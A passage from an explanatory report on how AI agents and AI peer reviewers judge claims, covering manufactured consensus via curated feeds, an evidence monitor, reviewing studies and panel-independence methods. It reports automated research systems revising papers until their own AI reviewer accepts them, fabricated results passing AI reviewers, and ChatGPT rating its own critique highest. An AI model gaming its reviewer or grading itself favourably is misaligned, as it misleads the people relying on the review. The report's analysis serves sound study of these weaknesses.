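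Voting was unlikely to help, because Condorcet's theorem implies that when independent voters are each wrong more often than right, their majority is wrong even more often. If five independent agents each accepted a rumour 73% of the time, roughly the average here, their majority would accept it 87% of the time. The actual majorities were closer to the individual rate, as one would expect if runs of the same model on the same feed mostly reach the same answer. The judge had the original posts and could have noticed the missing link, but it also had five reports that described the link as established.

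An operator can manufacture consensus among agents it does not control by choosing what they read. The agents' owners may be honest and unconnected, but anyone who counts the agents' reports will find several apparently separate analysts in agreement.

Several features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so an agent that accepted one went beyond its evidence but was not necessarily wrong. The agents could not search outside the feed. Preparing the feeds in a simpler way lowered acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours from 77.0% to 26.8%, so the high rates reflect a capable adversary rather than ordinary conditions on social media. The models were mostly small or old, and although the panel included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, it had none of the strongest models of late 2026.

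### An evidence monitor

Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks how a claim relates to the posts behind it. A language model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim, only make it more plausible, count against it, or be irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the feed as a whole strongly promotes the claim but no single post would establish it. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals may suggest that an airport has closed, but it would take a post such as an official notice to establish it.

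The researchers tested the monitor on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and prepared the feeds in the same way for both. When the alarm sounded, the agents received a warning that no post directly supported the claim. They could also now answer "uncertain", which counted as not accepting the claim. Accuracy rose in all four models, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names of people and places and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with fictional ones.

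Much of this improvement could come from agents accepting fewer claims of any kind. An agent that accepted no claims would be right about all 158 rumours and score 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the versions with fictional names, and each scored lower with real names. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing separately whether a monitor makes agents better at checking support or just less likely to accept any claim.

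The monitor raised the alarm for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of feeds that listed posts about the same events in chronological order. But it found a post that directly established the claim for only 38.8% of the true claims, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. The current version cannot combine evidence from several posts, and true conclusions often depend on this, as when two altitude readings show that a plane was descending fast. The alarm is therefore better used as a reason to look for more evidence than as a verdict on the claim.

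## AI reviewers and AI-written research

Peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is the best-measured case of AI reviewing claims it helped to write. Some large computing conferences publish their reviews, and a few have run experiments on their own reviewers.

Reviewers already use AI heavily, with and without permission. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The machine-learning conference ICML allowed some of its 2026 reviewers limited use of language models and barred the rest from using them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. *How Well Do LLMs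 Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector's estimate that about 21% of the reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were written entirely by AI.

Authors use AI at least as much as reviewers do. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI-use statements of 160 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions. None reported working without AI, and 24 reported that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own.

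### Reviews of single papers

An AI review of a single paper can now be better than one from a well-paid expert, according to King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on draft papers before journal submission. The study used 134 reviews of 124 papers, ranging from statistical analyses to purely qualitative work. The human reviews were unusually good. Most authors who answered a survey rated their review highly, and former editors of major journals said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

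Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In the other, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, listed the topics that mattered for each paper and then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which. Former journal editors also judged a sample of these pairs of AI and human reviews blind.

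In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on every criterion, by wide margins. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and about a third as many incorrect claims, proportionally, as the human reviews. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors chose the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

An AI judge may give a review a higher score just because it is written in an AI's style. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 model-judged measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites of human reviews. Most of the measures shifted, even though the rewrites kept the meaning and changed only the wording or layout. King and Worthington anticipated this problem, so they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

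However, rewriting a review does not correct for errors that the AI reviewer and the AI judge share. If Claude and GPT-5.5 misunderstand a method in the same way, GPT-5.5 will give Claude credit for a mistaken criticism. Given the editors' verdicts, this probably doesn't explain the whole result. But Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors can't properly judge a review's scientific depth if they haven't read the paper as closely as its authors or a dedicated reviewer. The editors' preference is therefore good evidence that AI reviews are thorough and useful to read, but weaker evidence that their criticisms are right.

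Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the CMU Paper Reviewer project, expert scientists judged every item in each review, and GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This comparison is demanding because if a paper had three human reviewers, an equally good AI would come first only 25% of the time, ignoring ties.

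### The AAAI survey

AAAI's system read each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final review. Each review cost less than a dollar. The reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have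 struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

These ratings probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews somewhat. Raters knew which reviews came from AI, and authors have less reason to resent a review that can't recommend rejection. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews, but less strongly than authors did.

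In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports a similar weakness in finance, where an AI referee could judge whether a paper was correct and clearly written, but not whether it was important. This weakness might not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but a conference that can accept only a quarter of its submissions must also judge importance.

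### The ICML trial

ICML provides the best evidence on what happens when a conference lets its reviewers use AI. Its permissive policy let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to assess a paper or draft a review. Kim, Deng and colleagues started with the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted this policy and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers who were banned from using AI.

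| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The senior researchers who oversaw the process rated reviews under the permissive policy very slightly higher, and the reviews' extra length may account for about half of that difference. The study also randomised some reviewers and compared their reviews of the same papers, and scores again barely differed.

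The trial is reassuring about the policy, but it did not test AI reviews. Many reviewers also ignored their instructions, which made the two groups more alike and could hide an effect. A detector classified 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as entirely human, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the detector is right, the policy changed how only about one review in eight was written, and the results would still be consistent with an average shift of half a point in those reviews. According to the survey, 92% of reviewers under the permissive policy used a language model, compared with 22.5% under the ban. With that larger gap, the results would be consistent with an average effect of at most about a tenth of a point.

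Equal averages also don't show that the same papers were accepted. If AI use had caused reviewers to accept a hundred weaker papers and reject a hundred better ones, the acceptance rate would not have changed.

### Planted errors

To test whether AI reviewers catch mistakes, rather than which reviews people prefer, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. It used preprints too new to be in any of the models' training data. Each had one clean copy and three altered ones, which usually contained four errors each: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle (a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text) to blatant (percentages that add up to more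 than 100).

The researchers tested twelve systems, including Skepthical, which they built. Skepthical runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and retrieves cited papers to check whether they support the claims. The table shows eight of the twelve systems.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
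| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on real reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

An AI review can therefore be a check that finds four errors in five or one that finds almost none. The systems were worst at checking citations. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of the misrepresented sources, and no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did.

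For most systems, the judges found fewer than 10% of the criticisms of clean copies to be clearly false. Criticisms of mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

The audit used a panel of three language models from different companies to decide whether each review had found each planted error, and people checked the panel's decisions for only one paper. The panel was unanimous 93.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence that its decisions were correct, since models often make the same mistakes. However, the judges had a much easier task than the reviewers, because they were given each error and only had to check whether the review mentioned it. The detection rates are therefore probably more trustworthy than a model's opinion of which review is better. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may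 differ from those that occur naturally.

AAAI's own test gave similar results. Its full system found 64% of 783 planted flaws, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The full system found 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of flaws related to a paper's significance.

Neither test included human reviewers, who may well do worse. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Newer models would probably score higher than the audit's best single model, GPT-5.5, which is no longer the strongest.

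### Leniency and disclosure

AI reviewers that favoured AI-written papers would be a serious problem as AI writes more of the literature. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. At first they seemed to find it at ICLR. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

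Comparing reviews of the same paper removed most of that difference. AI-assisted reviews gave human papers 0.24 extra points and AI-assisted papers 0.34, a gap small enough to be due to chance. AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviewers who use AI might also be more generous to begin with, so the leniency may not come from the AI.

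Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews without human help. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of the paper's quality. When they asked it to make the final decision from a paper's existing reviews, it accepted 19% of papers, while the conference had accepted 47% of them.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones vary widely in how strict they are. Leysen and colleagues asked six AI reviewers to rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 7% of the papers at least a weak accept, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 17%. The other four, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, rated between 80% and 99% that highly. ICLR itself accepted 27% of submissions in 2026. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order.

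Their experiment mainly tested how AI reviewers respond when authors disclose AI use. They changed only the AI-use statement in each paper. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision, three of the six reviewers marked the same paper down. Gemini 4 Argon took off the most, 0.48 points out of ten. When the statement said that AI had done everything, all six marked it down. Gemini 3.8 Flash then took off 4.12 points if it gave only a rating, but 0.51 if it wrote a review first.

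Small penalties can change decisions when many papers have similar scores. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27% of papers that a single AI reviewer scores highest. In the settings with a significant penalty, an accepted paper was 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected when it disclosed an agent's work than when the AI reviewed it again unchanged.

These reviewers lowered their ratings of papers with AI-run experiments without looking at any code or data, so a careful paper could lose as much as a careless one. Some caution might be reasonable if such experiments go wrong more often, but the penalty also gives authors a reason to understate what their agents did, which would make machine-written claims harder to identify. The study used one wording for each level of AI use, so a different wording might produce a different penalty.

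### Scores on repeated review

An AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores in response to identical requests. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's score was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that scores from a bare prompt varied by 2.8 points between identical runs, compared with 0.7 for a purpose-built reviewing system. In Leysen and colleagues' study, a model rated the same paper differently on two runs in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and whether it wrote a review first.

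The same instability affects AI judges of AI-written research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had models grade papers that research agents had written about open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade in all four runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual checks, but a paper had to pass every check at a given stage, so one changed answer could change the overall grade.

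Consistent scores are not necessarily informative. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent in some of its later decisions partly because it never let a paper through the first two stages. GPT-4o is also very consistent in giving almost every paper a 6 or a 7, but these scores give a conference almost no basis for choosing between papers.

Human reviewing is unstable as well. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been 75%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by much. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers can be significantly more consistent than these human committees. Greater consistency helps authors because their careers depend less on luck, but it does not show that the decisions are better,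 since a model run twice can repeat the same misjudgement.

### Systems that review their own research

Automated research systems often contain their own reviewer. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in 2024, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its reviewer used the same model to write five reviews of each paper and then make a final decision, so the five reviews count as far fewer than five independent ones.

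The problem gets worse if the system revises a paper until its reviewer accepts it. Suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. Acceptance on the first attempt multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four. Now suppose the system can make ten attempts, its revisions change the wording but not the flaw, and the reviewer's mistakes are random from one attempt to the next. A flawed paper then gets through 89% of the time and a sound one almost always, so acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.1. With a more consistent reviewer, repeated attempts would not help flawed papers in this way, but the same kinds of flaw would get through every time. Some respondents to the AAAI and ICML surveys worried more broadly about authors writing papers to please AI reviewers.

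Even an independent AI reviewer can miss a whole set of made-up results, because nothing in the paper has to look wrong. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another automated research system, warns that AI reviewers see only a paper's text and cannot tell whether it matches the experiments. Fabricated papers have passed AI reviewers in tests, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes the same weakness in AI vetting tools more generally.

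The planted errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit left some trace, such as two numbers that disagreed or a claim that didn't match the cited paper. The battery paper gives the same 12% figure throughout, so a reviewer that caught every planted error could still approve it. Human reviewers who read only the text would miss the misread column too, but in the closed loop it is possible that no person looked at the data at any stage. *Jr. AI Scientist* recommends giving AI reviewers the code and data as well as the text. Repeating the experiment would be an even stronger check.

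### From one good review to a reliable filter

A review can be very helpful to an author without helping anyone decide which papers to trust. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington therefore compared how well AI and human reviewers give advice. They say they did not measure whether the advice improved the papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewing as a whole.

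Valid criticisms alone cannot show which papers to accept, because almost every paper has real faults. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven each, and the judges found only 3% of the criticisms clearly false. A conference that rejected every paper with a valid criticism would reject nearly everything, so the reviewer must also weigh how much each fault matters. Respondents at AAAI found AI weakest at this. Long lists of minor faults also take up authors' time. Heng Li describes an AI review with more than 30 points and notes that authors normally have to answer every one. AAAI did not require this, and Li found no study of AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle, where authors must respond to each point.

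AI scores carry some information about which papers are better. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a Stanford system whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other. One AI score may therefore be worth roughly as much as one more human opinion, but this equivalence no longer holds when a conference replaces several people with several runs of one model.

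Suppose that any reviewer, human or AI, catches half of all serious errors. If human reviewers miss errors at random, three of them together catch 87.5%. If an AI reviewer catches every error of one kind and none of another, three runs still catch 50%. Across 10,000 papers, 1,000 of which contain a serious error, three human reviewers per paper would miss 125 errors of mixed kinds, while three AI runs per paper would miss 500 of the same kind. Readers would then find the same mistake in many papers that had passed review.

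Real reviewers fall between these extremes. People from the same field share blind spots, and a model's reviews vary a little from run to run. AI may also catch far more errors per review, which could outweigh the overlap. If an AI reviewer caught 70% of the errors and missed the same 30% every time, while each human reviewer independently caught 10%, three people would together find only about 27%. Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by giving several people and several AI reviewers the same copies of Zubeldia and colleagues' altered papers and counting the errors that each whole panel missed.

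## Keeping judgements independent

Adding a reviewer improves a panel only if the new reviewer would catch errors that the others miss. Under Goldman's condition, a measure meant to keep reviewers independent adds information only if it makes their agreement more likely when a claim is true than when it is false.

### Mixing models

The obvious first step is to use models from different companies, but such models still share many mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to which models will fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and measured how much a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is two texts joined, the distance between the texts is

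(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 2,000 bytes, the distance is 0.83. If it compresses to 1,500, because the program can reuse patterns from one answer in the other, the distance is 0.42. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the distance expected from the same answers with their bytes shuffled, to remove the effect of length and letter frequencies.

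On ten sets of test questions, models that were further apart by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The researchers also scored every possible panel of five models and tested the 200 most varied. Under majority vote, these panels gave about 18 wrong answers for every 20 from equally capable panels. Correct answers rose only slightly. The panels gave no answer unless three models agreed, so some of the avoided errors probably became unanswered questions. The questions had short, fixed answers, and the study did not test agents that search or review.

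Adding weaker models for variety can also make a panel worse. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with fully independent errors. Their majority is right only 79% of the time. Each weaker judge would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to beat the strong judge alone, and more often still if the judges' errors overlap. In practice, the nine-judge majority was less accurate than its best member on three of Kohli's four datasets.

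*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves which weights are best when the judges' accuracies are known and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, each judge's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. The strong judge in the example gets 2.20 and the other two get 0.41 each, so those two together can never outvote it. Using these weights requires a good estimate of each judge's accuracy on the kind of question being judged.

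### Private answers and different evidence

Having every agent record an answer before it reads anyone else's can limit conformity, and it requires only one extra answer per agent. In Shao's chat groups, unanimity was a more reliable sign of a correct answer when messages were hidden, but discussion led more groups to agree on the right answer. It therefore makes sense to keep the private answers and then let the agents talk. Recording answers first does not reduce errors that the agents shared from the start.

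Agents can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same misleading evidence. Giving them different sources reduces this risk. Suppose a source supports the right conclusion 80% of the time, and an agent misreads its source 10% of the time. A single agent is then right 74% of the time. The table shows the results for a panel of five if the sources' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Readings needed | Panel right |
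|---|---|---|
| Five agents read the same source | 5 | 79% |
| Each agent reads a different source | 5 | 89% |
| All five agents read all five sources | 25 | 89% to 94% |

In the last row, the panel first votes on what each source shows and then follows the majority of the sources. Its accuracy reaches 94% if the agents misread sources independently, and stays at 89% if they all misread the same ones. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having five sources instead of one. Hiding sources from some of the agents saves effort but does not itself make the panel more accurate.

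The hard part is finding sources that are really separate, since five web pages that repeat the battery paper's 12% figure count as one.

### Communities that share less

According to a well-known argument, hiding results can sometimes help. In Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), four medical researchers compare an old treatment with a new one. They understand the old treatment well, so using it teaches them nothing about which is better. Each uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better.

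The new treatment is in fact better. At first only C and D believe this, so only they try it, and both happen to get discouraging results. A discouraging result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment at first | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
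|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone shares results, all four fall below 50% and return to the old treatment. Nobody collects more data on the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the researchers keep their results to themselves, D keeps testing the new treatment and may get better results. The chance of two misleading results in a row is 16% here.

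Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers who saw only the results of two neighbours in a ring settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's. Those in the ring also took much longer, because the ring slows the spread of good results as well as bad ones.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage holds only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman's simulations gave the new treatment a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group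 found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group took 20.

The ring helps when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that sharing less data is an odd response to having too little of it. They suggest keeping some researchers on the less popular option, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. Either measure prevents the group from giving up on that option too early, and everyone can still see all the results. Rosenstock and colleagues do accept that a group needs a period of differing beliefs, which was true in all the models they discuss.

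This is a reason for agents to share data rather than verdicts alone, because bare verdicts can start an informational cascade. Neither Zollman's model nor the reply covers a fault that affects everyone's data, such as a badly calibrated instrument they all rely on, and no pattern of communication would correct such a fault.

### When a minority knows the answer

Majority voting also fails when most judges lack a fact that a few of them have. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

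Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to McCoy's figures, reported by RetailWire, a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, but the group had predicted that only 23% would. "No" was therefore surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it even though most of the students answered yes.

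The rule works because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. Suppose 60% of people vote yes, and 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. Everyone knows both rates and starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely. A person who leans towards yes then thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 78% will vote yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). A person who leans towards no thinks the chance is only 20%, and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 73%, but only 60% vote yes, so the rule picks "no".

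Now suppose nobody has heard of Harrisburg. People would vote the same way in both worlds, say 90% yes, and would predict 90%. Votes and predictions would match, apart from chance, so the rule couldn't identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues recognise this limit and claim only that the rule selects the best answer given the voters' evidence. Reviewers that have read only the battery paper have the same problem, because none of them knows about the misread column.

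On 490 questions, on topics including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. People in the general knowledge study mostly predicted fairly even splits, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models and concluded that it does no better than a majority vote. They proved that, if models do no worse than guessing and err independently, the correct answer's expected margin is at least as large under majority voting as under the rule. They attributed this to models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

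The proof is weaker evidence against the original rule than it appears, because a smaller margin does not necessarily mean more errors. With two options and equally accurate models, for example, their version of the rule always picks the same answer as the majority. They also estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often those answers coincide across a whole set of questions, instead of asking the models for predictions. An estimate made this way cannot reflect that most models get a particular question wrong. Asking each model directly would be a fairer test and would take only one more question per model.

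They also propose an "inverse" version of the rule, and methods that estimate each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. These beat majority voting on their benchmarks, which included general knowledge, preferences between chatbot answers and data from a maternal health programme. But Kohli found that a broadly similar method barely helped when judges' errors were strongly correlated, so the benefit probably depends on which models are on the panel.

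### Assigned critics

A group can also tell one agent to argue against whatever the others favour. This may reduce conformity, since a single dissenter greatly weakened the pressure to conform in Asch's experiments. But an agent told to object will object to true claims as well as false ones, so its objection alone is not evidence. The objection has to point to something others can check, such as a particular column in the data. Checking takes time, and in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, most of the AI systems' criticisms of the mathematics in unaltered machine-learning papers were false.

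In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (October 2026) suggest that a critic should not also decide how much the criticism counts. Under their proposal, whoever writes a critique gives no score, and someone else checks the critique and assigns the rating. They tried this on one paper, which the ICLR conference had rejected in 2025 after four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10.

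| Who wrote the critique | Who rated the paper from it | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | The same reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four original reviewers | ChatGPT-5.1 | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Four newly recruited people | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | ChatGPT-5.1 | 8 |

Most usefully, ChatGPT rated the written critique from the reviewer who gave a 3 as fitting a 6, without seeing the reviewer's score. An editor could then ask the reviewer to justify the low score. ChatGPT also checked every critique for faults such as superficial or inaccurate comments. It found at least one in each of the four human critiques and none in its own, to which it also attached one of the highest ratings in the study. Flagging every human review does little to help an editor choose between them, and a model should probably not check its own work.

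An experienced area chair (a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision) read the results and rejected the paper again. Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on a single paper with no agreed right answer, so they claim only to have shown that it is workable.

### People on the panel

People tend to make different errors from AI models, and Kohli's human panels had more effective votes than the AI ones. People can also correct a bias that affects every model on a panel. In a test described in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference, three times each. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. Repeating the reviews could not fix this, because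 a lenient model is lenient each time. These models are old, but current ones also differ widely in how strict they are.

Human judges lose some of their value if they see the AI's opinion first. The four people who rated the paper from ChatGPT's critique gave almost identical scores, while the original reviewers' scores ranged from 3 to 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored their judgements. Only two of the four consulted the paper itself. The other two relied entirely on the critique, so they could not catch anything ChatGPT had missed. All four found the task easier than a normal review, so reviewers may be tempted to work this way despite the risk.

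Survey results from a large conference are more encouraging. Verma notes that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs surveyed after AAAI's 2026 trial said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it had not. However, a review may influence people in ways they don't notice. It would be safer for reviewers to submit their own scores before the AI review appears, though this would require a full human review of every paper.

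A person at the end of the process may also just confirm what the others have said. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 area chairs in 2023. Some argued for papers they thought promising, while others deferred to the reviewers' consensus. If the reviewers are copies of one model, a chair who defers to them approves the decision without adding a new judgement.

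### Owners and disclosure

Identity checks address manufactured consensus by letting platforms count owners instead of accounts. If a platform knows that one company runs all 40 accounts praising the battery additive, it can show them as a single source. Limits on how much each person can submit also depend on identity checks. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced annual quotas for authors in June 2026, which would achieve little if one author could register under ten names.

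An identity check can show that accounts belong to different people, but those people may not have formed their opinions independently. Forty real employees of the company would pass, and so would 40 strangers who had all asked the same chatbot. The checks also discourage people who need anonymity, such as an engineer who knows that the additive does not work. A platform could make this less of a problem by verifying account owners privately and publishing only whether two accounts have the same owner.

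Disclosure could help readers allow for the overlap that remains. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) report in *greCAPTCHA* that many journals and conferences now require authors to report substantial AI use and to check what the AI produced. A statement of which model each reviewer used and what it read would help readers judge independence much more than "we used AI". But disclosure may put honest authors at a disadvantage, since the AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' study marked papers down for disclosing that an agent had run the experiments.

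### Asking authors about their own papers

Journals and conferences generally do not accept AI systems as authors and hold the named people responsible for everything in a paper. An author's name adds information if that person has checked the work, but the name alone does not show that they have. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints that contain leftover notes or blanks where results should be. One submission describes its figures as "simulated placeholder results". Such notes suggest that nobody read the final version carefully, though Shah cautions that they don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

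Nihar Shah is also one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, and in August 2026 he invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review. In its September summary, TMLR says that most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, one paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy and another missed the appointment. In the seven interviews that took place, one author answered everything, three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details, and three could not answer basic questions.

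Editors already thought these papers were poor, and Shah chose them informally, so the results are weak evidence about TMLR's authors in general. The exercise also took 20 to 25 hours, and TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of its submissions, up from 6% in 2023, so editors could not interview everyone.

An automated version may be cheaper. Payan and colleagues, who include Shah, built a system that writes questions about a paper and grades the author's answers in a supervised exam. They tested 31 researchers on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were almost useless because people could find the answers in the paper. Answers were much harder to fake when the questions asked people to explain an unstated choice or say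 when a method would fail.

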